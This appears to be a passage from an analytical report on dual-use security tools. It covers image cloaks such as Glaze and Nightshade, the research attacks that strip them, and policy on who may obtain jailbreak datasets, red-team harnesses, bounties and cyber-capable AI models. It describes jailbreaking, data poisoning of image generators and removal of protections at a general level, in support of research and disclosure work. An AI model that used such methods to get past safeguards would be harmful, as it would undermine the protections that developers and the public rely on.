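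Nightshade, from the same team, is meant for use against companies that scrape pictures in bulk. A generator that trains on enough Nightshade pictures learns to connect words with the wrong images. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt a Stable Diffusion model's response to one prompt, and that the damage spread to related ideas. The paper proposes the tool as a last defence against scrapers that ignore requests not to scrape. A DeviantArt post by sirielle, *Nightshade / The Glaze Project*, quotes the makers as wanting "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until buying a licence becomes worthwhile. Nightshade does not hide an artist's style, so the Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advises artists at risk of mimicry not to post pictures with Nightshade alone.

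### Who can get the tools

The Glaze application is free and runs without sending pictures to anyone. The Glaze Project says it is "not open source, so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". The team published the method in a research paper but keeps the program's code and exact settings secret. Nightshade is also free, and according to VentureBeat's *Nightshade the free tool that poisons AI models*, its licence at launch did not allow users to modify the underlying code or use the tool commercially.

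WebGlaze runs Glaze on the university's own server, for artists who work on phones, tablets or older computers. It is open by invitation only, to human artists who do not use AI to make their art. The Glaze Project says it requires invitations because it wants to keep the service free. According to Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what's next*, the team also checked each request to confirm that the applicant was human and to keep out people who might abuse the tools. In mid-2024 the team was receiving hundreds of requests a day through direct messages on social media, and many artists waited weeks or months.

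WebGlaze's vetting does more to limit use of its server than to keep anything secret, because anyone turned away can download the application, cloak as many pictures as they like and study the results. The wait is most likely to hurt artists without a powerful computer.

### The 2024 test

Robert Hönig, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in 2024. Anti-DreamBooth was meant to stop people making fake pictures of a particular person, but it also hinders style mimicry. The researchers could run the original source code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze's code was not public and its makers "were unable to share" it, so the researchers used version 1.1.1 of the Windows application as a black box.

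Hönig and colleagues give no further reason. Carlini works for Google, which makes image generators, but neither team, in its account, links the decision to his employer, and the Glaze team's stated policy is to keep the code closed to everyone. The team did give the same four researchers the script it had used to fine-tune generators in its own tests. The episode is therefore no evidence of how a gatekeeper should treat a tester's employer.

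The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They first used the cloaked pictures unchanged, then repeated the training after applying each of four removal methods. Most of these methods combined ordinary image-processing tools that already existed when the cloaks came out. For each artist, the generator made pictures from ten prompts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared each picture with one from a generator trained on the same artist's uncloaked work. Five workers voted on each pair, judging quality and style separately.

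The table shows the share of votes on style that went to copies from cloaked art. That share would be about half if the cloak made no visible difference and almost zero if it worked perfectly.

| Cloak | What the testers had | No removal attempted | Best single method | Best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Application only | 30.8% | 41.6% | 51.2% |
| Mist | Source code | 19.4% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
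| Anti-DreamBooth | Source code | 21.8% | 44.0% | 52.4% |

The votes on quality were similar, with the best single method winning between 39.4% and 45.0%. The last column somewhat overstates the attackers' success because it compares the best of four attempts at each picture with a single attempt from uncloaked art. A score just above 50% therefore does not mean that cloaked art is as easy to copy as uncloaked art, although a real forger can also make four attempts.

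In tests by Hönig and colleagues, Glaze did much worse than its makers had reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. In the makers' evaluation, copying failed for 4% of uncloaked pictures and succeeded for 6% of cloaked ones. Those figures imply that copies from cloaked art should win at most 10% of comparisons with copies from uncloaked art. Hönig and colleagues think small differences in fine-tuning explain most of the gap. The script they received from the Glaze team made worse copies even of uncloaked art, so the original test had probably used a fairly weak copying method. They needed the team's test script to find this out, but not Glaze's code.

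Protection also varied greatly between artists. After the best single removal method was applied, copies of one contemporary artist's Glazed work won only 12% of the votes on quality and 30% on style, while copies of another's won 54% and 58%. Each figure is a rough estimate from 50 votes, but the spread is too wide to be chance alone. Glaze gave artists no way to check how well their own work was protected.

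The judges were not artists, and the Glaze team has argued that ordinary online workers often lack the expertise to recognise successful mimicry. Hönig and colleagues approached artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that would expose the limits of tools they used. A few who saw copies of their own style agreed that the removal had worked. The researchers also point out that ordinary people buy art, so a copy that satisfies them can take work away from an artist.

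Glaze 2.0 and a new version of Mist came out after the user study ended. The researchers tried both on the work of one cartoon-style artist and found that the same method still allowed almost perfect mimicry. They did not repeat the full study. They concluded that such cloaks give a false sense of security and cannot become reliable, because the artist must act first and the forger can choose a method afterwards.

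### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the makers of all three cloaks before publishing in June 2024. The Glaze Project thanked them for sharing the results and for testing Glaze rigorously. It then built its own version of the best removal method and confirmed that the method removed much of Glaze 1's protection and some of Glaze 2.0's.

The team's first objection was that removal damages the picture. The method replaces much of the original with generated content, so the artist's detail disappears along with the cloak. Faces and textured or high-contrast work suffer most. Art with flat colours and smooth surfaces, such as cartoons, is easier to clean without much loss. A forger may therefore end up with poor material for learning a heavily textured style.

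That objection weakened when the researchers shared their attack code. The defenders added results from the code to their reply and acknowledged that it produced better pictures than their own version, which they had built from a description of the attack. Their version had made the attack look more damaging to the pictures, and so less useful to a forger, than it was.

The team also released Glaze 2.1, which was meant to resist this attack. Hönig and colleagues accept that the update protects against the methods they described, but they do not accept that it solves the problem, because attackers could design a new method to get around it and older pictures remain exposed.

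The two teams disagree most about whether a cloak is worth having if somebody will eventually break it. The Glaze team took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none and shouldn't be released. It replied that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful even though they are imperfect. It argued that artists suffer harm every day, and that most understand they will have to update their tools and cloak their pictures again. It thought the researchers underestimated what artists are willing to do to protect their work.

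The comparison with virus scanners is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but Hönig and colleagues have a narrower worry, that an artist who trusts a weak cloak will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The comparison doesn't address that worry, because an updated scanner protects the same computer from then on, whereas a new version of Glaze does nothing for a picture that a forger has already saved.

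### Attacks before and after

In late 2023, Bochuan Cao and colleagues published IMPRESS, a method for removing cloaks, after sharing their paper and code with the Glaze team. Shan and colleagues responded that IMPRESS worked poorly on artists unfamiliar to the generator, that an automated score exaggerated its success, and that it blurred even uncloaked pictures. The 2024 study used human judges instead of an automated score. Its best method, which was not IMPRESS, worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%).

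Shan and colleagues also asked whether US copyright law protects cloaks. The law forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to protected works, but it is unclear whether a cloak is such a measure. If it is, an artist might be able to sue someone who removes it, even after the technical protection has failed.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built LightShed using cloaking tools that anyone can run. They cloaked pictures, trained a model to recognise what the tools had added, and used it to find and remove the same kind of change in other pictures. LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. The researchers also report success against Glaze and several other cloaks, and found that a single model could recognise more than one cloak.

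Detecting Nightshade and removing it affect artists differently. A company that can detect it might leave those pictures out of its training data, which is what many of the artists want. If the company can also remove it, it can train on the pictures as though the artist had done nothing, and Nightshade no longer discourages it from ignoring the artist's refusal.

LightShed's project page offers the code by email request, for research only. The team published the finding and the general method so that artists would know about the weakness, but did not release the code publicly because it would save a scraper the most work. The University of Cambridge, where lead researcher Hanna Foerster is based, presented the work as a call for better protection, not as an attack on the tools.

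By early 2026, removing cloaks no longer required special software. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that general-purpose image-editing models can strip many kinds of protective change from images with a simple written instruction. They ran eight case studies on six protection schemes, including watermarks, defences against deepfakes and Mist, without knowing how each scheme worked. In a user study on Mist, their approach clearly beat LightShed. More capable image models were better at removal, so the problem is likely to grow as models improve. The researchers also tried to build cloaks that would withstand their own attack, but failed with both schemes they tried.

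They told the makers of the affected schemes and put their code online for everyone. Murtuza Jadliwala of the University of Texas at San Antonio worked on both this study and LightShed, which had the opposite policy on code. The difference makes sense because LightShed's code gives its user more help. It saves them from building and training a specialised model, while the later attack needs little more than an image editor that anyone can already use.

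### Did closed code delay a break?

There is little sign that withholding Glaze's code kept outsiders from trying to bypass it. Around the time of the tool's release in 2023, Spawning, a company that helps artists opt out of AI training, tested Glaze and reported that it had apparently bypassed the protection. *We tested Glaze art cloaking* promised to share the findings with the developers. Spawning had some stake in the result because it had its own approach to protecting artists. But the Glaze Project itself included attempts to bypass Glaze "in the wild" in a conference presentation that year.

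The 2024 study allows a rough comparison between closed and open code. Against the best single removal method, Glaze, whose code is closed, scored two or three percentage points better on style than the two cloaks with public code. Each figure is based on about 500 votes, so a gap that small could easily be chance. When nobody attempted removal, Glaze was the weakest of the three.

This comparison is limited because the researchers used the same simple methods on all three cloaks and did not study Mist's public code to design an attack specifically for it. Someone who could read Glaze's code might build a more effective attack than any published so far, particularly against a version like 2.1 that already resists the simple methods. Secrecy may have prevented such an attack, but forgers have had little need for one.

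Keeping the code closed does little to protect Glaze because attackers can get most of what they need from the application, by running it on any picture and comparing the result with the original as often as they like. The Glaze Project argues that these comparisons should not help much, because the change differs from one picture to the next and is hard to work out. If the changes were that unpredictable, they would act like the replaceable key in Kerckhoffs's second and third rules, and the team could publish the code at little risk. But *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* notes that later analyses found recurring patterns in Glaze's changes, and LightShed learned to remove such patterns from examples alone.

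Secrecy also makes Glaze harder to evaluate. When Hönig and colleagues tested version 2.0, they could choose the highest level of protection but did not know which settings it used. Pleimling and colleagues favored methods with public code, models and data so that others could reproduce their results. Such a preference makes a closed tool more likely to be left out of comparisons, and its users then learn less about how it performs against new attacks.

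### Who pays when a weakness comes to light late?

Artists bear most of the harm when a cloak is broken. Glaze had been available for about 15 months when the 2024 study appeared, and anyone who had saved cloaked pictures during that time could then remove the cloaks. A forger could also save pictures and wait for removal methods to improve.

The makers' testing sometimes came too late, too. The first version of WebGlaze used an automated score to check whether a picture had enough protection. In autumn 2023, the Glaze Project found that the score did not always detect when the original style was still visible in the copies, and replaced the check with strength settings for each broad type of art. Artists who relied on the old check may already have posted pictures with less protection than they thought.

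How much harm this does depends on what the artists would have done without a cloak. An artist who would have posted the picture anyway loses some time and a little image quality, while one who would have kept it offline has now exposed it. The second group may be large. Shawn Shan of the Glaze team said in UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* that most of the artists the team spoke to had already acted against AI models, and that they had begun taking work down or posting only low-resolution copies. After seeing Glaze's results, over 90% said they would use it. Neither side in the 2024 dispute measured how many artists posted more because of Glaze.

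The same interviews support the case for imperfect protection. Shan pointed out that hiding work hurts artists' careers because they get jobs by posting it. For artists who have to be visible, the realistic alternative to a weak cloak is often no cloak. A weak cloak may still deter a hobbyist who doesn't know how to remove it, or make copies of a textured style noticeably worse. It is much less effective against a company that can automate removal once and apply it to millions of pictures. Cheap image editors are now making removal easier for hobbyists too.

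Artists could judge this better if they knew how well a cloak worked on their own pictures. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the same cloak at the same strength protects some artworks much better than others. Its method, PATINA, runs one short trial on a picture and predicts how well a range of cloaks and strengths would protect it. It then picks the weakest that should be enough, and warns the artist if none is. PATINA predicts how well a generator can learn from the cloaked picture, but an artist would also need to know how much protection is left after someone tries to remove the cloak.

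The Glaze team could reduce the harm from weaknesses discovered late by giving a few outside testers the code before each major release, under a confidentiality agreement, and publishing what they find. The code might leak, as Microsoft's early warnings did in 2012. But attackers have managed without the code so far, so a leak would probably help them only a little. Finding a weakness before release would keep artists from posting pictures that they can never protect again.

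## Who should be able to obtain jailbreak datasets and red-team software?

The researchers who defeated Glaze could run it on their own computers for as long as they liked. People who test a large AI model usually have to use it through an account, which the model's owner can close. They also need attacks and software to run them, so they depend on the people who publish attacks as well as on the company whose model they are testing.

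### Requests, jailbreaks, answers and harnesses

People use the phrase "jailbreak dataset" for several things that help attackers to very different degrees. The simplest is a list of plainly worded requests that a safe model should refuse, such as a request for help writing a scam email. Such a list barely helps attackers, since a scammer already knows what to ask for. A list written by weapons specialists could be an exception, because it might show a beginner which problems they would need to solve.

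A working jailbreak is useful to an attacker because someone with no skill can copy it and get answers that the model would otherwise refuse. Its value depends on how much the model knows and whether the company has blocked the jailbreak. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones, so a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work elsewhere.

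Some datasets also include the answers that models gave after a successful jailbreak. Many of these are wrong, vague or easy to find elsewhere. But an accurate answer to a dangerous question is useful even to someone who never uses the model, and the company can't undo its release by updating the model's safeguards.

A red-team harness mostly saves work. Defenders need this more than attackers do, because a developer measuring how often a model fails must run and score many trials, while an attacker can stop at the first success. Some harnesses can also search for new jailbreaks automatically, which helps attackers. But a programmer with an AI coding assistant could build a basic harness fairly quickly, so withholding existing ones would probably not delay a capable attacker for long.

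### What is public and what is hidden

HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, combines a list of harmful requests with code that runs attacks and scores the results. *JailbreakBench* (2024) describes a public collection of attack prompts, the models' responses and judgements of whether each attack worked, along with the settings, success rate and number of attempts. The paper acknowledges that other researchers had hesitated to publish such material because people might misuse it, but argues that developers can use it to train models to resist attacks.

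The Allen Institute for AI released WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 examples for safety training, in 2024. It pairs harmful requests, both plain and disguised, with refusals, so developers can train a model to refuse them using data that doesn't contain the dangerous answers. Users have to give their details and accept the institute's rules on responsible use, but nobody reviews individual requests for access.

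MLCommons, an industry consortium that tests AI systems, withholds more of its material. For its safety test, *AILuminate* (2025), it hired suppliers to write 24,000 prompts in English. It divided them equally into a practice set, which developers can use to look for problems, and an official set, which MLCommons uses to grade systems. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons publishes 10% of the practice set, provides the rest on request, and keeps the official set confidential.

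The best-known harnesses are free and open source. NVIDIA's garak checks a model for known weaknesses, much as a vulnerability scanner checks a network. Microsoft's PyRIT gives professional red teams components for building their own tests. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs many kinds of AI evaluation, including tests of safeguards. Anthropic's Petri uses one AI model to hold long conversations with the model under test and another to score the transcripts.

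| Name | Main contents | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, and code to run and score attacks | Anyone |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests, jailbreaks and models' answers | Anyone |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests and jailbreaks, paired with refusals | Anyone who gives details and accepts the rules |
| AILuminate, public sample | 1,200 practice prompts | Anyone |
| AILuminate, full practice set | 12,000 prompts | People who ask MLCommons |
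| AILuminate, official set | 12,000 prompts | Nobody outside the test's operation |
| garak, PyRIT, Inspect and Petri | Harnesses | Anyone |

The tightest restriction covers MLCommons's official test prompts, which give attackers little, while anyone can download JailbreakBench's working attacks and the answers they produced. MLCommons hides its prompts for a reason other than preventing misuse.

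### Three reasons for withholding

MLCommons wants to stop developers from training their models on the test. A model that has learned to refuse 12,000 particular prompts may still answer similar ones, so its grade would be too high. *AILuminate* calls this overfitting, and MLCommons has written reserve prompts partly to detect it. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1% of the official prompts but to 5% of fresh ones written to the same specification. Its developer has probably trained it on the official prompts or very similar ones. MLCommons can also move reserve prompts into the official set, which makes knowing the old ones less useful.

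Restricted access serves this purpose well because the prompts only need to be kept from a fairly small number of developers with an interest in the result. But to grade a model that runs on a company's servers, a tester has to send the prompts to that company, which could record them. Hiding the prompts also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test is any good. The public sample helps, though readers have to trust that the official prompts resemble it.

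Preventing misuse is a weaker reason to restrict most of this material. A registration form like WildJailbreak's creates a record and may put off a casual user, but a determined attacker can give a false name. Even careful vetting may not keep the material from attackers for long. Cobalt Strike's vetting failed once criminals had a single leaked copy, and a text file is easier to pass on than commercial software because it has no licence check to remove. Restriction is most useful during the short time when a new jailbreak still works and the company is fixing it, or where the model's answers are themselves dangerous.

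JailbreakBench's decision to publish models' answers was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now. One of the models it covers is Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model whose answers on dangerous subjects probably added little to what a web search would find. The strongest models of 2026 can find new flaws in widely used software and cryptography. A researcher who gets such a model to write a working attack could report that it did so, and give a score, without publishing the attack.

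Some gatekeepers also want to protect people from disturbing content, such as descriptions of abuse. Vetting does little to help, because the researchers who pass it are the ones who will read the material. A clear warning, and files that nobody can open by accident, would protect other people just as well. Researchers who read a lot of it may need breaks and support from their employers.

### What openness gives defenders

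Publishing jailbreaks lets other teams check a result. If one team reports that a defence blocks 95% of attacks and another reports 70% for a different defence, readers can't tell whether the defences or the attacks differ unless both teams used the same prompts and scoring method. The settings and attempt counts in JailbreakBench let other teams repeat a test. In the Glaze dispute, the researchers could explain the gap between the two teams' results only after they had the makers' test script.

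Small developers also benefit from open access. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model may have nobody who specialises in attacking AI systems. With a free harness and a public dataset, one of its programmers can find the best-known failures before customers do. A programme that vets applicants would probably exclude many such companies, because a gatekeeper with limited staff tends to favour applicants it has heard of.

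A published jailbreak is less useful to attackers once companies have blocked it. Blocking works best for models that run on a company's own servers, where one update protects everyone. Companies can't update downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a jailbreak keeps working on those. But someone who has a model's parameters can train the safeguards away, so a published prompt probably adds little to what they can already do.

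Fixed sets of old attacks overstate how strong a defence is, because developers have had time to prepare for them. The main uses of a public dataset, training and testing, therefore conflict. *JailbreakBench* encourages developers to train on its attacks, but a good score on those attacks means much less once they do. MLCommons addresses this by keeping separate sets for practice and grading. Other gatekeepers could do the same by publishing old attacks for training and having an independent body hold newer ones for testing.

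Harnesses and plain lists of requests can therefore be open to everyone with little risk. Coordinated disclosure is a reasonable approach for a jailbreak that still works, provided the tester also tells the makers of any other models the jailbreak works on. Accurate answers to dangerous questions should stay with the few people who need them to confirm the flaw.

### How terms of service deter testers

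A tester who has attacks and a harness still needs permission to use them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. AI companies generally forbid users to seek the harmful outputs that a safety tester tries to produce. A tester who breaks these rules can lose their account or face a lawsuit. Only Google and Inflection gave users reasons for enforcement decisions, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

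The researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, the account of an artist who found that its image generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their email addresses and payment cards made it hard to open a new account.

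Many researchers need the same account for other work, so even a small risk of losing it can change what they study. Longpre and colleagues report that some chose milder problems or shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers did much of their testing on Meta's Llama models, partly because they could download them and had no account to lose. As a result, outsiders may know most about the models that are easiest to test, whether or not those pose the greatest risk.

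This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with safety research. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether. The discussions show that the fear exists and that suspensions happen, but nobody has measured how much research the rules prevent.

The companies have these rules because a hundred requests for help with a weapon may look the same whether they come from a researcher or from someone who wants the weapon. If a company ignored such activity whenever a user claimed to be a researcher, anyone could get around its safeguards by making that claim.

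### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. As part of the legal protection, a company would treat this research as authorised under anti-hacking law and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued a tester, the company would say publicly that the tester had acted in good faith.

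In return, testers would have to stay within the systems covered by the policy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not harm users or disrupt services. If they came across someone else's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Several companies had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into another user's account. They excluded jailbreaks and other ways of producing forbidden content. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered removing that discretion the most important change, because a company embarrassed by a finding should not be the only judge of the person who made it. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its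 safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though its exact scope remained unclear.

The proposal also includes a "technical safe harbour", under which companies would try not to suspend good-faith testers and would reinstate any they suspended by mistake. Universities or non-profit bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access, and would be responsible for misuse by the people they approved. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. A company unwilling to let outside bodies approve researchers could instead run a public appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers.

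Longpre and colleagues argue that a legal safe harbour would not help malicious users, because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. This argument works well for most harms. Someone who makes a chatbot produce insults and then claims to be a researcher has done little damage, and a court or reviewer can examine the claim afterwards. The argument is less convincing for a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, because proving bad faith later would not take the information back. Requiring approval in advance makes more sense for dangers of that kind.

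The security company HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, which pay outsiders who report flaws. In January 2026 it took up part of the proposal by announcing a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, with standard terms that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Participating companies promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if third parties bring claims (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). They can display a banner showing that they have adopted the terms. The framework is voluntary, so it protects only people who test the systems of companies that join.

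### Reporting a flaw that many models share

A tester who finds a jailbreak also needs to know whom to tell. Longpre and Appel describe a 2025 proposal by 34 authors, including people from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and several universities. They say many researchers don't report flaws, or report them to only one developer even though other developers' systems have the same flaw. Many companies offer only an email address for such reports.

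Under the proposal, testers fill in a standard form stating which system they tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, and which of the company's policies the output broke. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, testers should also report how often the bad output appears. A jailbreak that works nine times in ten may need a very different response from one that works once in a thousand.

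Testers would send the form to a new AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone affected, such as the model's developer, the sites that host it and the companies that build products on it. The centre would also decide how long to keep sensitive details from the public. In the software cases described earlier, often a single maker could release a fix, but an AI flaw may need separate fixes from several competing companies. The slowest company's users would still be exposed after publication.

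Companies have improved their own channels for reporting jailbreaks, but each still serves one company, so a report to Anthropic does not warn OpenAI or Google. In 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can report jailbreaks that unlock Claude Fable 5's hacking abilities. It also published a draft scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are, since some unlock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful help. If companies and governments adopted a common scale, testers could more easily show which findings needed urgent attention.

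### What US law protects

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing computers without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under it for good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, while trying to avoid harm and using the findings mainly to promote security or safety.

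A tester who checks whether a chatbot discriminates against women or produces sexual images of real people may not be looking for a security flaw. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still bring a civil case or close an account. Civil claims are a realistic worry. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

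The department later considered doing more for AI testers, as Federal News Network reported in *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. But in January 2026 Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the 2022 policy still did not necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and presented its own framework as an interim step for industry.

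Copyright law posed another possible risk, because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing access controls. The ban might also cover image cloaks. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in AI models. HackerOne and others asked to extend the exemption to research into other harmful outputs, and the Justice Department wrote that such research was valuable.

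The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the companies' terms of service and their enforcement restricted it, not section 1201, so an exemption would not have helped.

The refusal still gave testers a decision they can cite if they are threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office believes several common ways of testing AI safeguards do not by themselves break that section. The Center, whose staff supported the researchers in the proceeding, also warns that other techniques may still break the law and that the decision offers no protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

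For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office said in October 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). That would extend the exemption for good-faith security research until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February. Even a broad exemption for AI research would not stop a company from closing a tester's account.

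New state laws could make companies more cautious. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate developers, and none contains a safe harbour for people who use AI in security research. A Michigan bill would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. A developer might respond by blocking anything that resembles an attack, including work by a researcher whose client has agreed to the test. That researcher is using the model to test other systems, but a company that blocks such work could easily also block people testing the model itself.

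### Bounties that keep the results secret

AI companies pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, but usually on the companies' own terms. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its open safety bounty and runs private programmes for some of the most serious kinds. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological safety test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* invited a vetted list of testers and reviewed applications from others. Everyone accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

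OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted still sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has run similar programmes since 2024. One in 2025 was by invitation only, but *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) said the company would also accept reports of universal jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects from people outside the programme.

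These programmes reach people whom a company might not hire, and they permit testers to do what the ordinary terms of use forbid. Vetting is also easier to justify here than for a public jailbreak dataset, because a successful tester may see accurate answers about biological weapons. Vetting can still exclude good testers. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, suggests that companies let people without a track record prove their skill in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

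Secrecy about results is harder to defend. The same post counted only six rewarded reports in OpenAI's open safety bounty, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. The author thought the most likely explanation was that the systems were robust, but too few people may have known about the bounty, or OpenAI may have accepted too few reports. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why. They learn even less from a private programme with a full non-disclosure agreement.

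Ordinary disclosure rules can be less restrictive. Anthropic's policy for security flaws, as Johnson describes it, bars researchers from revealing a flaw to anyone else without notice from the company. The company says in the policy that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A similar rule for biology bounties could keep the prompts and answers secret indefinitely while letting testers announce, after a fixed period, that they had broken the safeguards, which model they had tested and how long it took. Attackers would learn very little from this, and customers and governments could find out when a safeguard had failed even if the company preferred not to tell them.

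## How do AI companies choose who may use their strongest cybersecurity models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now switch off some of their models' safeguards for users they have vetted. Many security professionals need this because a model that refuses to write an attack can't show whether a suspected flaw is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed at first about which users should qualify, and the rules have changed repeatedly since February 2026.

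### Three ways to favour defenders

Differential access means controlling who can use an AI model's hacking capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Denying access to everyone can instead favor attackers, who may steal a model, build one, or download an open-weight model that is only slightly weaker, while defenders who follow the rules go without.

A developer can promote access, manage it or deny it by default. Promoting access suits models that add little danger. The developer may publish the model for anyone to download, or subsidise it for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. Managing access means checking who applicants are, giving them only the abilities their work requires and monitoring their use. This takes staff and slows adoption, so it makes sense to start with applicants whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. Denying by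 default reserves the most dangerous models for a handful of defenders or, at the extreme, for the developer and governments. Other organisations can still benefit if someone with access tests their systems.

The choice also depends on how much damage an attack on the defender would do, and how safely the defender could handle a dangerous tool. Keystone defenders, such as the maker of a widely used operating system, rank high on both counts and are the natural first users. Low-maturity critical actors, such as a small water company, provide something essential but may have no security staff, so they need a finished product or someone to do the work more than they need a powerful model. Lower-criticality force multipliers, such as independent researchers, run nothing essential but can make many people safer. Deciding whether to give them access is difficult because they may be highly skilled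 but have no employer to vouch for them or secure their computers.

### A short list and an identity check

Anthropic came close to denying access by default when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source software, and for penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

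The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not release them safely. Limiting access to a short list meant the makers of the most important software could start repairs before that happened.

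OpenAI relied on identity checks instead. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program began in February 2026 as a pilot that eased restrictions for users who verified their identity. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, OpenAI extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company wanted to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, who works on security at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

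OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies were more alike than this suggests. Users who passed OpenAI's identity check got fewer refusals from its existing models, but OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its new model for security work, to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Anthropic probably also had a more capable model to withhold. On the US government test described earlier, Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after GPT-5.4-Cyber.

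In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The test for joining, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, its roughly 200 partners made up at most one in a thousand of them.

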